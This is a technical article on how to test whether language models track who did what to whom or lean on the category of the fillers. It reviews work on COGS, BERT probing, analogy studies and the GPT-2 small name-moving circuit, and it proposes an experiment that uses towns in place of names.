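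Hewitt recommends starting new tokens at the average of the existing embeddings, which keeps the model from assigning them too much probability. But a test that requires the model to tell two new tokens apart needs a different vector for each. Hewitt also describes drawing vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the existing embeddings. This gives the vectors realistic lengths and keeps them distinct, provided the tester uses the full covariance. Hewitt's example code divides the covariance by 100,000, so its new vectors are nearly identical.

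### Checking that the model can copy the filler

Before interpreting a failure, a tester needs to know whether the model can use the filler at all. A tester can use Land and Bartolo's check for this. They give a model repetitive prompts that would lead it to repeat almost any normal token, and flag a token if its probability stays below 1% in all of them. They tested the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained in each model. In GPT-2 Medium, 49 of the 999 tested tokens were flagged, many of them fragments of usernames or other unusual strings.

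This check uses one token at a time, so it does not directly show whether the model can distinguish two new ones. A better control for the name task would be a repeating list such as "Lisbon, Cairo, Lisbon, Cairo, Lisbon," which should continue with "Cairo". The model has to tell the fillers apart and output the right one, but the list has no giver or recipient to track. The tester should run the list in both orders and compare the probabilities of the two fillers used in the role test.

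If the model fails on the list, its failure on the sentence is little evidence about roles. If it can complete the list but not the sentence, a restriction to names becomes more plausible, although the oddness of the sentence could also explain the failure. A tester who can train the model can add Kim and colleagues' comparison between trained and new uses as a control, to check whether the new word works in a sentence before changing its role.

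Success on new fillers does not fully rule out a category gate, such as one that admits only people, especially when the fillers are invented words or random vectors. A model can infer from "went to the store" that an unknown word probably refers to a person. If a later layer adds the feature "is a person" to that word's vector, the word may pass the gate. Lisbon is a better test because the model already categorizes it as a city, but context can partly override that category too. To rule out a gate, the tester also needs to check which features the model assigns to the fillers inside the sentence.

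## Familiar words in unfamiliar roles

A tester can avoid the problems of new tokens by using words the model already knows and changing only the roles they fill. *COGS*, the benchmark with the hedgehog sentences, does this with a small fragment of English. A model has to translate "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that includes eat.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁, the hedgehog, is the agent of x₂, the eating. The subscripts are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from 0.

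Only one training sentence contains "hedgehog", while 1,000 test sentences use it in a new role, as the object in sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog". The benchmark has 21 such cases, including nouns seen only as objects in training and verbs seen only in the active voice. An answer counts as correct only if the whole formula matches.

Kim and Linzen, who designed the benchmark, trained a transformer and two LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on this data alone. On new sentences like those in training, all three networks scored between 96% and 99%. On the 21 cases, the transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM that read in one direction 32%, and the LSTM that read in both directions 16%. The table shows the cases in which a noun changes roles, and results from a second experiment with 100 training sentences for each restricted word.

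| Restricted noun | Transformer, 1 sentence | Transformer, 100 sentences | One-way LSTM, 1 sentence | One-way LSTM, 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun, subject to object | 31% | 86% | 18% | 91% |
| Name, subject to object | 30% | 54% | 6% | 54% |
| Common noun, object to subject | 87% | 86% | 51% | 97% |
| Name, object to subject | 45% | 81% | 4% | 32% |

The extra sentences all kept the noun in its old role. If the networks had been learning to associate "hedgehog" with the role of subject, 100 examples should have strengthened the association and lowered accuracy on objects. Accuracy rose instead, so much of the original failure probably came from having barely learned the word. But each row of the table depends on a single noun, so the gap between 31% and 87% may reflect a difference between "hedgehog" and "cockroach" rather than between the two directions.

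Another case separates a noun's role in the event from its place in the sentence. In training, "cobra" is always an agent, as in "A cobra helped a dog". In "The cobra froze", it is still the subject, but it undergoes the freezing. The transformer got 69% of these sentences right. To do so, it had to work out the role from the verb, since neither the noun's role in training nor its position in the sentence would have given the right answer.

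Later networks have nearly solved the cases that involve single words. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that this network scored over 99% on single-word cases but 0% on cases that require a new sentence structure. One of these is a role swap for phrases like "the cake on the plate", which appear only as objects in the training data but as subjects in the test. Making transformers deeper, up to 32 layers, did not help with such cases.

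Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with roles. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores. Variable numbering could cause some failures, because a longer subject shifts the number of every word after it. A network that correctly identified who did what could still get a number wrong and receive no credit. A network can also represent roles systematically in its internal states and still generalize poorly in its answers.

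*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) objects that the single-word cases only require a model to fill fixed templates. This is a fair criticism of COGS as a test of grammar, but these cases are the useful ones here because a role rule has to fill a template with a word that never occupied that slot. Success on them rules out a table that stores a role for each word, but a gate remains possible. Hundreds of other nouns appear in both roles in training, so a network could apply its rule to "hedgehog" only because it has recognized the word as a noun.

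### Teaching a model what kind of word "blick" is

Some tests with new words resemble COGS but measure something else. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, taught BERT-large new words from a few contexts that reveal their part of speech, then tested them in others. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) illustrates the design with "the blick", where "blick" is probably a noun, and "they dax", where "dax" is probably a verb. The model should then rate "I went to a blick" above "I went to a dax".

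BERT-large could do this to a degree, though Kim and Smolensky call the ability limited in several ways. It also learned slowly. According to *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024), it needed up to 50 rounds of training at a high learning rate to tell the categories apart.

Success here is evidence of category abstraction, the rival explanation for success on held-out names. The model has already learned where nouns can go, so it only has to classify "blick" as a noun. It can pass without representing who did what in a sentence.

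*Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) gives direct evidence that the category is enough. In a repeat of the experiment, the vectors of the new words moved toward those of known words from the same category during training. The researchers then skipped the training and gave new tokens vectors from the region where the known members of a category lie. BERT scored well above chance on several pairs of categories, although it had not been trained on any sentence containing these tokens.

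A tester could turn this into a test of roles by teaching the model "blick" only as a subject and then asking who was chased in "The dog chased the blick". The versions of COGS with invented words come close to this test.

### When word meaning and word order disagree

In ordinary text, a noun's meaning usually indicates its role. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, cite an experiment in which English and Russian speakers successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject of a clause without seeing the word order or the context. Given "chef", "onion" and "chopped", almost anyone would pick "chef" as the subject. A language model could therefore often identify roles correctly by using category as a proxy, and only sentences that break the usual pattern would reveal that it was doing so.

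Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on 88 unfinished sentences from a study of human readers. The sentences come in pairs, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". "Served" is a good continuation of the first, where the waitress acts, but not of the second, where the customer does. Both nouns refer to people, so the useful cue is narrower: the usual roles of waitresses and customers in a restaurant.

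BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right order than in the reversed one for 86.4% of the items, and the smaller BERT-base did so for 75%. The differences were often tiny, and when Ettinger required a gap of more than one percentage point, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. For people filling in the blank, the gap averaged about 23 points.

In the restaurant example, both models ranked "served" first in both noun orders, so the association between the words determined the top choice. But word order also had a large effect, since reversing the nouns lowered the probability of "served" by 0.6 in BERT-large and 0.37 in BERT-base.

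The two models also differed in how much of the sentence they used. BERT-large's top five guesses included the continuation people gave most often for 37.5% of the items. Replacing the object noun with a generic word cut this to 18.2%, and replacing the subject cut it to 21.6%. BERT-base started at 27.3%, and the same replacements lowered its score by only 1.2 and 4.6 points. It seems to have relied mostly on one noun or the other, which is not enough to determine who did what to whom.

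A model that predicts the wrong verb may still represent the roles correctly, because it may lack information about what customers typically do to waitresses. Ettinger considers such gaps a likely cause of the low scores. People show a similar pattern at first. The N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, suggests that readers expect "served" about equally in both word orders, even though their considered answers take the order into account.

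Papadimitriou and colleagues traced this competition between category and role through the layers of BERT and GPT-2. They trained probes to tell from a noun's vector whether it was a subject or an object, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. For nouns in their usual role, the probes were accurate at every layer. For nouns in an unusual role, such as inanimate subjects, the probes' answers followed the noun's category in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. Average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer because most nouns in real text are in their usual role.

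The researchers called a noun unusual if a probe on its embedding, before any context, predicted the wrong role, so the poor start for these nouns is partly a result of the design. The informative result is that the later layers corrected the prediction.

To check that the correction came from word order, the researchers swapped subjects and objects to make pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef", which differ only in word order. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. When the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences whose words had moved by up to two places, accuracy on unusual nouns was close to chance, so knowing roughly where a noun appears is not enough to classify it.

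Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used *reversible* sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the one acting. The meanings of the words therefore gave no cue to who did what. For example, "The lawyer saved the author" means the same as "The author was saved by the lawyer" and the opposite of "The author saved the lawyer". The researchers compared the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion) produced for such sentences.

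In all four models, the vector for the original sentence was closer to the one with the opposite meaning than to the passive with the same meaning. The researchers estimated that this holds for at least 95% of sentence sets in BERT and for 77% to 91% in Llama 2. These figures are for the last layer, but the pattern held across layers. In contrast, 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive to be more similar to the original. Sentence form therefore affected the models' vectors more than roles did, but the comparison did not involve category.

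Cosine similarity reflects what dominates a vector, so it could miss information about roles in a small part of it. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and recipient. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman", and tested each classifier on structures it had not seen. Guessing would score 50%, and most classifiers that read the models' internal vectors scored below 60%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, scored 59% to 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out.

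Attention was more informative. A classifier using one head in layer 11 of BERT reached 79%, compared with about 70% for a similar measure based on people's ratings. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the recipient in most structures, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence. The researchers analyzed heads only in BERT and did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on this head.

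The weak result for internal vectors seems to conflict with the findings of Papadimitriou and colleagues, possibly because the two teams read vectors from different tokens. Papadimitriou and colleagues read the vector of the noun itself. Denning and colleagues read the vector of a single token that stood for the whole sentence, which in three of the models was the final period. A model may not need information about the roles at the period to predict what follows it.

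Denning and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of all the tokens, with similar results, but averaging can erase information about roles. Suppose a model marks roles by adding an "agent" component to one noun's vector and a "patient" component to the other's. The averages for "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" would then both contain lawyer, author, agent and patient in equal parts. The two averages would be identical, even though the individual token vectors encode who saved whom.

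### Analogies over unfamiliar alphabets

Reasoning puzzles don't have to describe a sensible event, so they allow more radical changes of fillers. In a letter-string analogy, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "pqrs" in the same way. The usual answer is "pqrt", which replaces the last letter with its successor. If a model has learned this as a rule about slots, the rule should also work with other symbols, as long as the model has learned their order.

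Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve a wide range of analogy problems without worked examples. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 on variants of the letter-string problems that were less likely to occur in training data, including some with larger steps between letters, and concluded that the original claim might not hold up.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shuffled alphabets and on alphabets made of symbols. They also checked whether the models understood the basics of these unfamiliar alphabets. On the simpler problems, the models' accuracy fell sharply with the unfamiliar alphabets, while people's remained high.

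*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or an invented list of symbols. Children and adults easily transferred the rules to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did not. The models were given the Greek letters as written names, such as "alpha", so these items were also longer than the Latin letters.

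In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) present evidence that language models can solve the new variants too. They attribute the failures to difficulty with counting. With a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's place in the list and count forward from there, and a model can be bad at this but still understand the analogy.

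The reply is plausible because a new alphabet both replaces the fillers with symbols from an unfamiliar category and removes the memorized order that makes "t" an immediate answer after "s". Testing whether a model can give the next symbol in the list would not fully settle whether the reply is right, since a model might move one step correctly and still miscount two.

Comparing different kinds of puzzle would be more informative. Turning "abbcd" into "abcd" only requires noticing that a letter repeats, so a solver doesn't need to know the alphabet. If counting is the problem, models should still solve such puzzles with shuffled letters or symbols and fail mainly on puzzles that require finding a successor. If the models' rules depend on familiar letters, both kinds should become harder.

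All these scores come from older models. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and the newest models in the analogy studies date from 2024. The results show that a model can do well on familiar fillers and badly on unfamiliar ones, but they are a poor guide to how often the models of 2025 and 2026 do so. COGS is still in use, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) includes it among four standard benchmarks.

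### Telling a missing rule from an odd sentence

A model trained to predict text learns what people usually write, and people rarely write that an onion chopped a chef. If a model given that sentence identifies the chef as the one chopping, it may be unable to compute the roles, or it may compute them but still output the more plausible reading. Kim and Linzen raise a similar problem for COGS, which contains odd sentences such as "A muffin was blessed". They expect no difficulty for networks trained from scratch, which have not learned which events are plausible, but warn that pretrained models may have trouble.

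Reversible sentences sound natural in either order, since lawyers and authors can save each other. A model that relies only on category must guess which noun fills which role, so success is evidence against the model using category as a proxy for role. But these sentences cannot show what the model does when category and role conflict. They also don't test whether category acts as a gate, because both nouns are ordinary words for people.

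A better test uses reversible sentences together with plausible and implausible ones. The earlier calculation for names and towns still applies, with plausible sentences as the familiar arrangement and implausible ones as the reversed one. If a model follows the roles in a share *r* of sentences, follows the category in a share *p* and guesses in the remaining share *g*, it should score *r* + *p*/2 + *g*/2 on reversible sentences, where the category gives no answer. If the shares stay the same, that is exactly halfway between its scores on the other two kinds. For example, a model that scores 95% on plausible sentences and 35% on implausible ones should score 65% on reversible ones. If it also scores 95% on reversible sentences, the shares are not constant. The model can work out the roles when nothing opposes them, and it fails on implausible sentences because something overrides the roles,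 possibly the category of the nouns or a general preference for sensible events.

Nonce words such as "blick" remove the expectations attached to particular nouns. Other researchers have used random real words, in the style of the linguist Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas". As Papadimitriou and colleagues point out, both methods produce sentences whose words hardly ever occur together, so the model again gets unusual input. Success is still good evidence that the model does not need the familiar meanings, but failure could be due to the strangeness of the text.

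A tester can also keep the conflict but remove the oddness by choosing a different verb. "The onion made the chef cry" has an inanimate subject and a human object, but it describes an ordinary event. A model that always treats the person as the cause will get it wrong, and implausibility can't explain the error. These sentences are harder to produce in large numbers than swapped ones because each verb has to suit its nouns.

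The same idea would improve the test of indirect object identification with towns. It makes little sense for Lisbon and Cairo to go to a store, but countries do lend each other money. "When Norway and Iceland met at the summit, Iceland gave a loan to" should continue with "Norway". This sentence keeps the repetition that identifies the giver and uses fillers that are not first names. Still, writers often describe countries as if they were people, so a model may have learned a broader category, such as "can act", that includes both Iceland and Mary.

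## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Norway and Iceland can show whether a model gives the right answer with unfamiliar fillers, but not which parts of the model produce that answer. Wang and colleagues traced those parts in GPT-2 small for sentences with first names. They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call such a set of parts, together with the connections between them, a *circuit*.

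The main route through this circuit has three stages. At the second "John", *Duplicate Token Heads* attend to the first "John" and write its position into the vector. At the last word, "to", *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for "subject") read this information and pass on a signal that lowers attention to John. *Name Mover Heads*, also at "to", then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the token they attend to.

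The other heads have supporting roles. *Previous Token Heads* and *Induction Heads* provide a second way to detect that "John" has occurred before. Two *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident. Eight *Backup Name Mover Heads* take over when the three Name Mover Heads fail. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

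Wang and colleagues match the three main kinds of head to the three steps of their algorithm. The first step, identifying all the earlier names, refers to a category, but none of the heads has the job of recognizing names. Duplicate Token Heads detect repetition, which the algorithm needs for its second step, removing the names that occur twice. Some part of the model must still perform the first step, because "store" also occurs only once, and a model that output any unrepeated word could answer "store". GPT-2 small might use a category gate, excluding "store" because it isn't a name. Or it might use a role computation, excluding "store" by its place in the sentence, since "and" joins Mary to John, while "store" is only where they went.

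### What activation patching can detect

Wang and colleagues found the heads with variants of *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state on one input with its state on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic method as three runs of the model. For the name task, they could be:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, where John is the giver, and save its internal state.
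2. Run it on an altered sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
3. Run it on the altered sentence again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the first run.

If the third run moves the model's answer toward "Mary", the head carries information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer.

Researchers usually measure the change in the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the receiver minus the score of the giver, so a positive value means that the model prefers the right answer. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the name task, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Zhang and Nanda put the effect of a patch on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery:

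effect = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD original − LD altered)

Here LD is the logit difference between the same two names in all three runs. If LD is 3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the altered one and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that moving a saved state from the original run into the altered one tests whether that part of the model is enough to restore the answer. Moving a state from the altered run into the original tests whether the model needs that part. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can do the same job, because restoring one may be enough to recover the answer while disrupting one may change nothing.

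An ordinary patch affects every later part of the network, so Wang and colleagues developed *path patching*, which changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later part. Working backward from the answer, they found the Name Mover Heads by patching the direct route to the logits, then found the S-Inhibition Heads by patching the route to the inputs that determine where the Name Mover Heads attend.

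All of these methods detect only parts whose state differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a part that encodes that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing on both prompts.

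The name task has the same limitation. For path patching, Wang and colleagues took replacement states from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Susan and Peter went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda list five ways to alter a sentence for this task, including new names, a different giver and a different order. In all their examples, every slot still contains a name, so a part of the model that only detects whether a word is a name would behave the same before and after the change.

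### What survives mean ablation

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads were enough by disabling the others with *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The reference sentences again had three unrelated names, and the researchers averaged each template separately so that each position kept its grammatical function. With only the 26 heads working normally, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

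Suppose a head's output at the position of the first name is **s** + **v**, where **s** is the same for every name and **v** depends on the particular names and on which one repeats. Averaging over many names removes most of the information in **v** but leaves **s** unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their example of what survives is the fact that a head is outputting a name.

This could hide a gate. Suppose a head G adds a marker for "name" at the positions of Mary and John, and the Name Mover Heads attend only to positions with that marker. Path patching doesn't detect G, because G adds the same marker in the replacement sentence. The researchers therefore leave G out of the 26-head circuit and disable it with mean ablation. But the average of a constant marker is the marker itself, so the Name Mover Heads still receive it, and the circuit passes the test even though it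 depends on G.

A gate might not need a separate head. The embeddings of first names already share a component, so the Name Mover Heads could detect names directly. Wang and colleagues never ablated the embeddings, and a circuit diagram would not reveal such detection, because it shows which heads matter and how they connect, but not which features of a token each head responds to.

The method also left the *MLPs* working. These are the parts of each layer that transform the vector at each position separately. In an additional experiment, disabling the first layer's MLP made the model prefer the giver on average, and disabling all the later MLPs together had a similar effect. Some of these MLPs may add or strengthen a category feature, but they do so much else that the result is weak evidence for such a feature.

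### Parts that work without names

Several heads in the circuit detect repetition among arbitrary tokens, not just names. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 tokens drawn at random from its whole vocabulary, followed by the same 100 tokens. Two of the three Duplicate Token Heads attended strongly to the earlier copy of each token. The two main Induction Heads and both Previous Token Heads also behaved as expected.

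The exception was head 0.10 (head 10 in the first layer, layer 0). It did not stand out on random tokens, but in ordinary web text it attended to a token's earlier occurrence when that token was a repeated name. This is the most direct sign of a category gate in the circuit, but it comes from an informal look at the head's attention. The researchers note that the head finds duplicates only over a short range, and in the random sequences each copy came 100 tokens after the original. Either distance or category could therefore explain why the head did not stand out on random tokens. Repeating random tokens or town names a few words apart would separate the two explanations.

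Head 0.10 affects the answer. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Duplicate Token Heads in the circuit, the logit difference was 0.60. When they left head 0.10 active and disabled only the other two, it was 1.66. So if head 0.10 responds only to names, the circuit should still detect a repeated town, but less well than a repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda ran an experiment that might have exposed a dependence on category. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added a large amount of random noise to its embedding. The noise damages the feature "is a name" as well as the token's identity. Under noise, head 0.10 appeared to make the model worse at the task, and its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. But the noise also destroyed the match between the two Johns, so there was no duplicate for the head to detect. The experiment left the first mentions of both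 names intact, so it could not reveal a gate that acts on them.

The signal that suppresses attention to John also seems to depend little on category. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads send two kinds of information: where the repeated name first occurred, and which name it is. They separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

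2.31 · *P* + 0.99 · *T*

where *P* is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. *T* is 1 if the information about the token is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name, and −1 if it comes from the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the token. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes the main part of the signal as an instruction to avoid the first or second name.

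Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, give stronger evidence that the position signal works without information about the filler. They replaced the output of one S-Inhibition Head with a scaled copy of a fixed vector, which came from the head's weights and so contained nothing about the names in the sentence. At one end of the scale, a Name Mover Head avoided the first name, and at the other end it avoided the second, whichever name the sentence repeated. They also used this mechanism to improve GPT-2 small's recall of objects from a list, often by more than 20%, so the signal works for objects as well as people.

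A position signal affects which candidate the Name Mover Heads avoid, but it doesn't determine which words count as candidates. If the circuit has a gate, it is most likely in these heads. Wang and colleagues measured how well the heads copy by calculating which tokens each one would promote if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. But they made this measurement only for names. On the repeated random tokens, most of the name-moving heads affected the score of the correct next token, which suggests that at least some of them also copy other words.

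Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, provide a way to test this without running the model. They multiply a head's weights by the embeddings and output vectors to get a score for every pair of tokens, which shows how strongly attention to one token promotes the other. They can then measure any relation, such as copying a name or turning a country into its capital, with

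relation score = (pairs whose second token is among the *k* tokens the first promotes most) / (all pairs tested)

Their method classifies all three Name Mover Heads as name-copying heads. In one of the larger models they tested, disabling the heads that scored highest for copying names reduced accuracy on name-copying prompts from 100% to 24%, without reducing accuracy on other tasks. Disabling random heads had no effect. Some models therefore seem to have heads that are especially important for copying names. The same score for towns is missing for the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small.

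### Changing the sentence but keeping the names

Most later work on the task has kept first names as fillers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) balances the order of the two names across many templates. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces part of the mechanism in a recurrent network. These studies show whether the findings extend to other sentence patterns or architectures, but not whether the mechanism works for other categories of filler.

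Several experiments repeat both names to test the claim that the model removes repeated names. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence about the gift. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the added sentence was about John, the giver, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

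*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* examines the circuit on similar passages that mention Mary once or twice more before John gives the drink. With one extra mention, the full model preferred the right name in about 89% of cases. A model that removed every repeated name would have had no candidates left. The table gives the average logit differences, with the last column showing those for the circuit after the researchers restored connections from the extra mentions of the receiver.

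| Times the receiver's name occurs | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with restored connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on the new sentences because the ablation determined which name it suppressed. In that circuit, only the second "John" has a working connection to the heads that detect duplicates, since mean ablation replaces the other connections with averages. The circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" also repeats, and it always suppresses "John". The researchers call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. Here the ablation supplies information that the circuit would otherwise have to compute, and ablation might also supply the feature "is a name" in this way.

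In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while two others still attend mainly to "John". All 26 heads remain important, and the new circuits differ from the old one only by having more connections. The model also does better when the receiver comes first in the sentence, so it partly relies on order.

These results show that the three-step algorithm doesn't accurately describe the model, even for names. They don't fully establish what the model does instead, because John is both the giver in the last clause and the person mentioned most recently. A sentence such as "John, who was standing beside Mary, gave a drink to" would separate the two.

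An informal forum experiment from August 2026 repeated the receiver's name in a less prominent place. In one version the two people went to "Mary Park", and in the other they went to a park with an unrelated name, such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the model preferred the right name in 94.5% of the "Mary Park" versions and 95.4% of the others. Repeating the name had a much smaller effect than in Wang and colleagues' passages, perhaps because "Mary" is now part of a park's name and not the subject of a sentence. If so, the model uses more than the fact that the token "Mary" has occurred twice. But the sentences differ in other ways, and the experiment included no patching, so it cannot show which parts of the model keep the answer correct.

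All the experiments with repeated names change only the template. The two people in the opening clause still have first names, so a model with a gate that admits only first names could produce all these results.

### Copying colors instead of names

The best evidence about other fillers comes from a task whose answer is a color. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave GPT-2 medium a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asked for the color of the pencil. Each prompt began with one solved example. They used the medium model because GPT-2 small did poorly on the task, and they first confirmed that the medium model has a circuit for names similar to the small model's.

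Among the most important 2% of heads for the name and color tasks, 32 were in at least one of the two circuits and 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. The shared heads include those that detect repetition and those that copy the answer. In the color task, the repeated word is "pencil", and three *content gatherer heads* use it to direct attention toward the right color. They replace the three S-Inhibition Heads and one Negative Name Mover Head in the name task.

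Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. In another task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The circuit for that task has 18 components and shares only three of them with the name task and four with the color task.

GPT-2 medium gave the right color in only 49.6% of cases, although it always chose one of the three colors in the list. The S-Inhibition Heads were active but did not single out the wrong colors. The researchers forced these heads and the Negative Name Mover Head to attend to the wrong colors, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Forcing only the S-Inhibition Heads raised it to 81.5%. The heads that copy the answer then gave less attention to the wrong colors, just as they give less attention to John in the name task. The link between suppression and copying therefore works for colors as well as names,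 at least when the researchers make the suppressing heads attend to the wrong colors.

This is evidence that not every part of the circuit is limited to names. The evidence is only partial because the sentence, the question and the relation between the words changed along with the fillers. The color task also has no giver or receiver, and no candidate answer repeats within the list. The overlap therefore does not show that GPT-2 medium would find the receiver if the giver and receiver were colors or towns.

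Two tasks can also share a head that does something different in each. Elhelo and Geva find that some of the mover heads in GPT-2 medium copy names and others copy colors, which suggests more specialization than the overlap does. One mover head, 19.15, attended unusually strongly to the word "brown". It can also promote a country's capital when it attends to the country. A test with Norway and Iceland could therefore have a problem that a test with names doesn't, because a head that attends to "Norway" might promote "Oslo".

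The color task raises the possibility of a more flexible gate. The model never answered "necklace" or "lighter", so it restricted its answers to colors, presumably because of the question and the solved example. It may similarly restrict its answers to people after "gave a drink to". Such a gate would depend on what the sentence calls for, so it might let towns through when the sentence calls for a town.

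### The missing cross-category experiment

A search of research preprints found no tests of the name task with towns, objects, invented words or symbols in place of the names, although informal tests may exist on blogs and forums. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary laptop, so the experiment would need little computing power.

The test needs a sentence that suits both people and towns. One example is "When Lisbon and Cairo signed the agreement, Cairo sent a letter to", since city governments sign agreements and send letters. The sentence is just as natural with Susan and Peter in place of the cities. The tester would use the same template for five kinds of filler pair, put the letter's receiver first in half of the sentences, and keep only fillers that pass the copying control for unusual tokens.

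The logit difference is a better measure here than the share of sentences in which the right filler is the model's top prediction. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49% on the original task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. The lower figure may come from counting an answer as right only if the model ranks it above every other token, including words such as "the". The model might rank such words above the right town more often than above the right name, even if it correctly prefers Lisbon to Cairo.

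The table shows what each account predicts for the logit difference, and then which of the two fillers it predicts the Name Mover Heads will attend to more.

| Fillers | Category as gate | Category as proxy | Role computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two held-out names | Positive; receiver | Near zero; no preference | Positive; receiver |
| Two towns | Near zero; little to either | Near zero; little to either | Positive; receiver |
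| Name receives, town gives | Positive; name | Positive; name | Positive; name |
| Town receives, name gives | Near zero; little to either | Negative; name | Positive; town |
| Two invented words | Near zero; little to either | Near zero; little to either | Positive; receiver |

GPT-2 small succeeds when both fillers are names, so it cannot be relying only on token category as a proxy for role. It could still use category when one filler is a name and the other is not, so these mixed pairs are worth testing.

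The mixed pairs need a correction, because the model may simply consider names more likely than towns after "sent a letter to". Let *R* be the effect of the roles and *B* the model's general preference for names. If the two effects add up, the logit differences are

name receives: *R* + *B*

town receives: *R* − *B*

*R* is then half the sum of the two results, and *B* is half the difference. If the results are 5 and 1, *R* is 3 and *B* is 2, so the model prefers names but the roles have a larger effect. If they are 3.5 and −1.5, *R* is 1 and *B* is 2.5, so the model favors the name even when the town is the correct recipient. A tester can check *B* separately with a sentence in which neither candidate repeats, such as "When Susan and Cairo signed the agreement, Oslo sent a letter to".

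A positive *R* would not rule out a gate. If the gate admits only names, the model can still suppress a repeated name, so the logit difference might be 3.5 when the name receives and 0 when it gives, which would make *R* 1.75. The pair of towns is the more important test because it leaves no name to suppress or copy.

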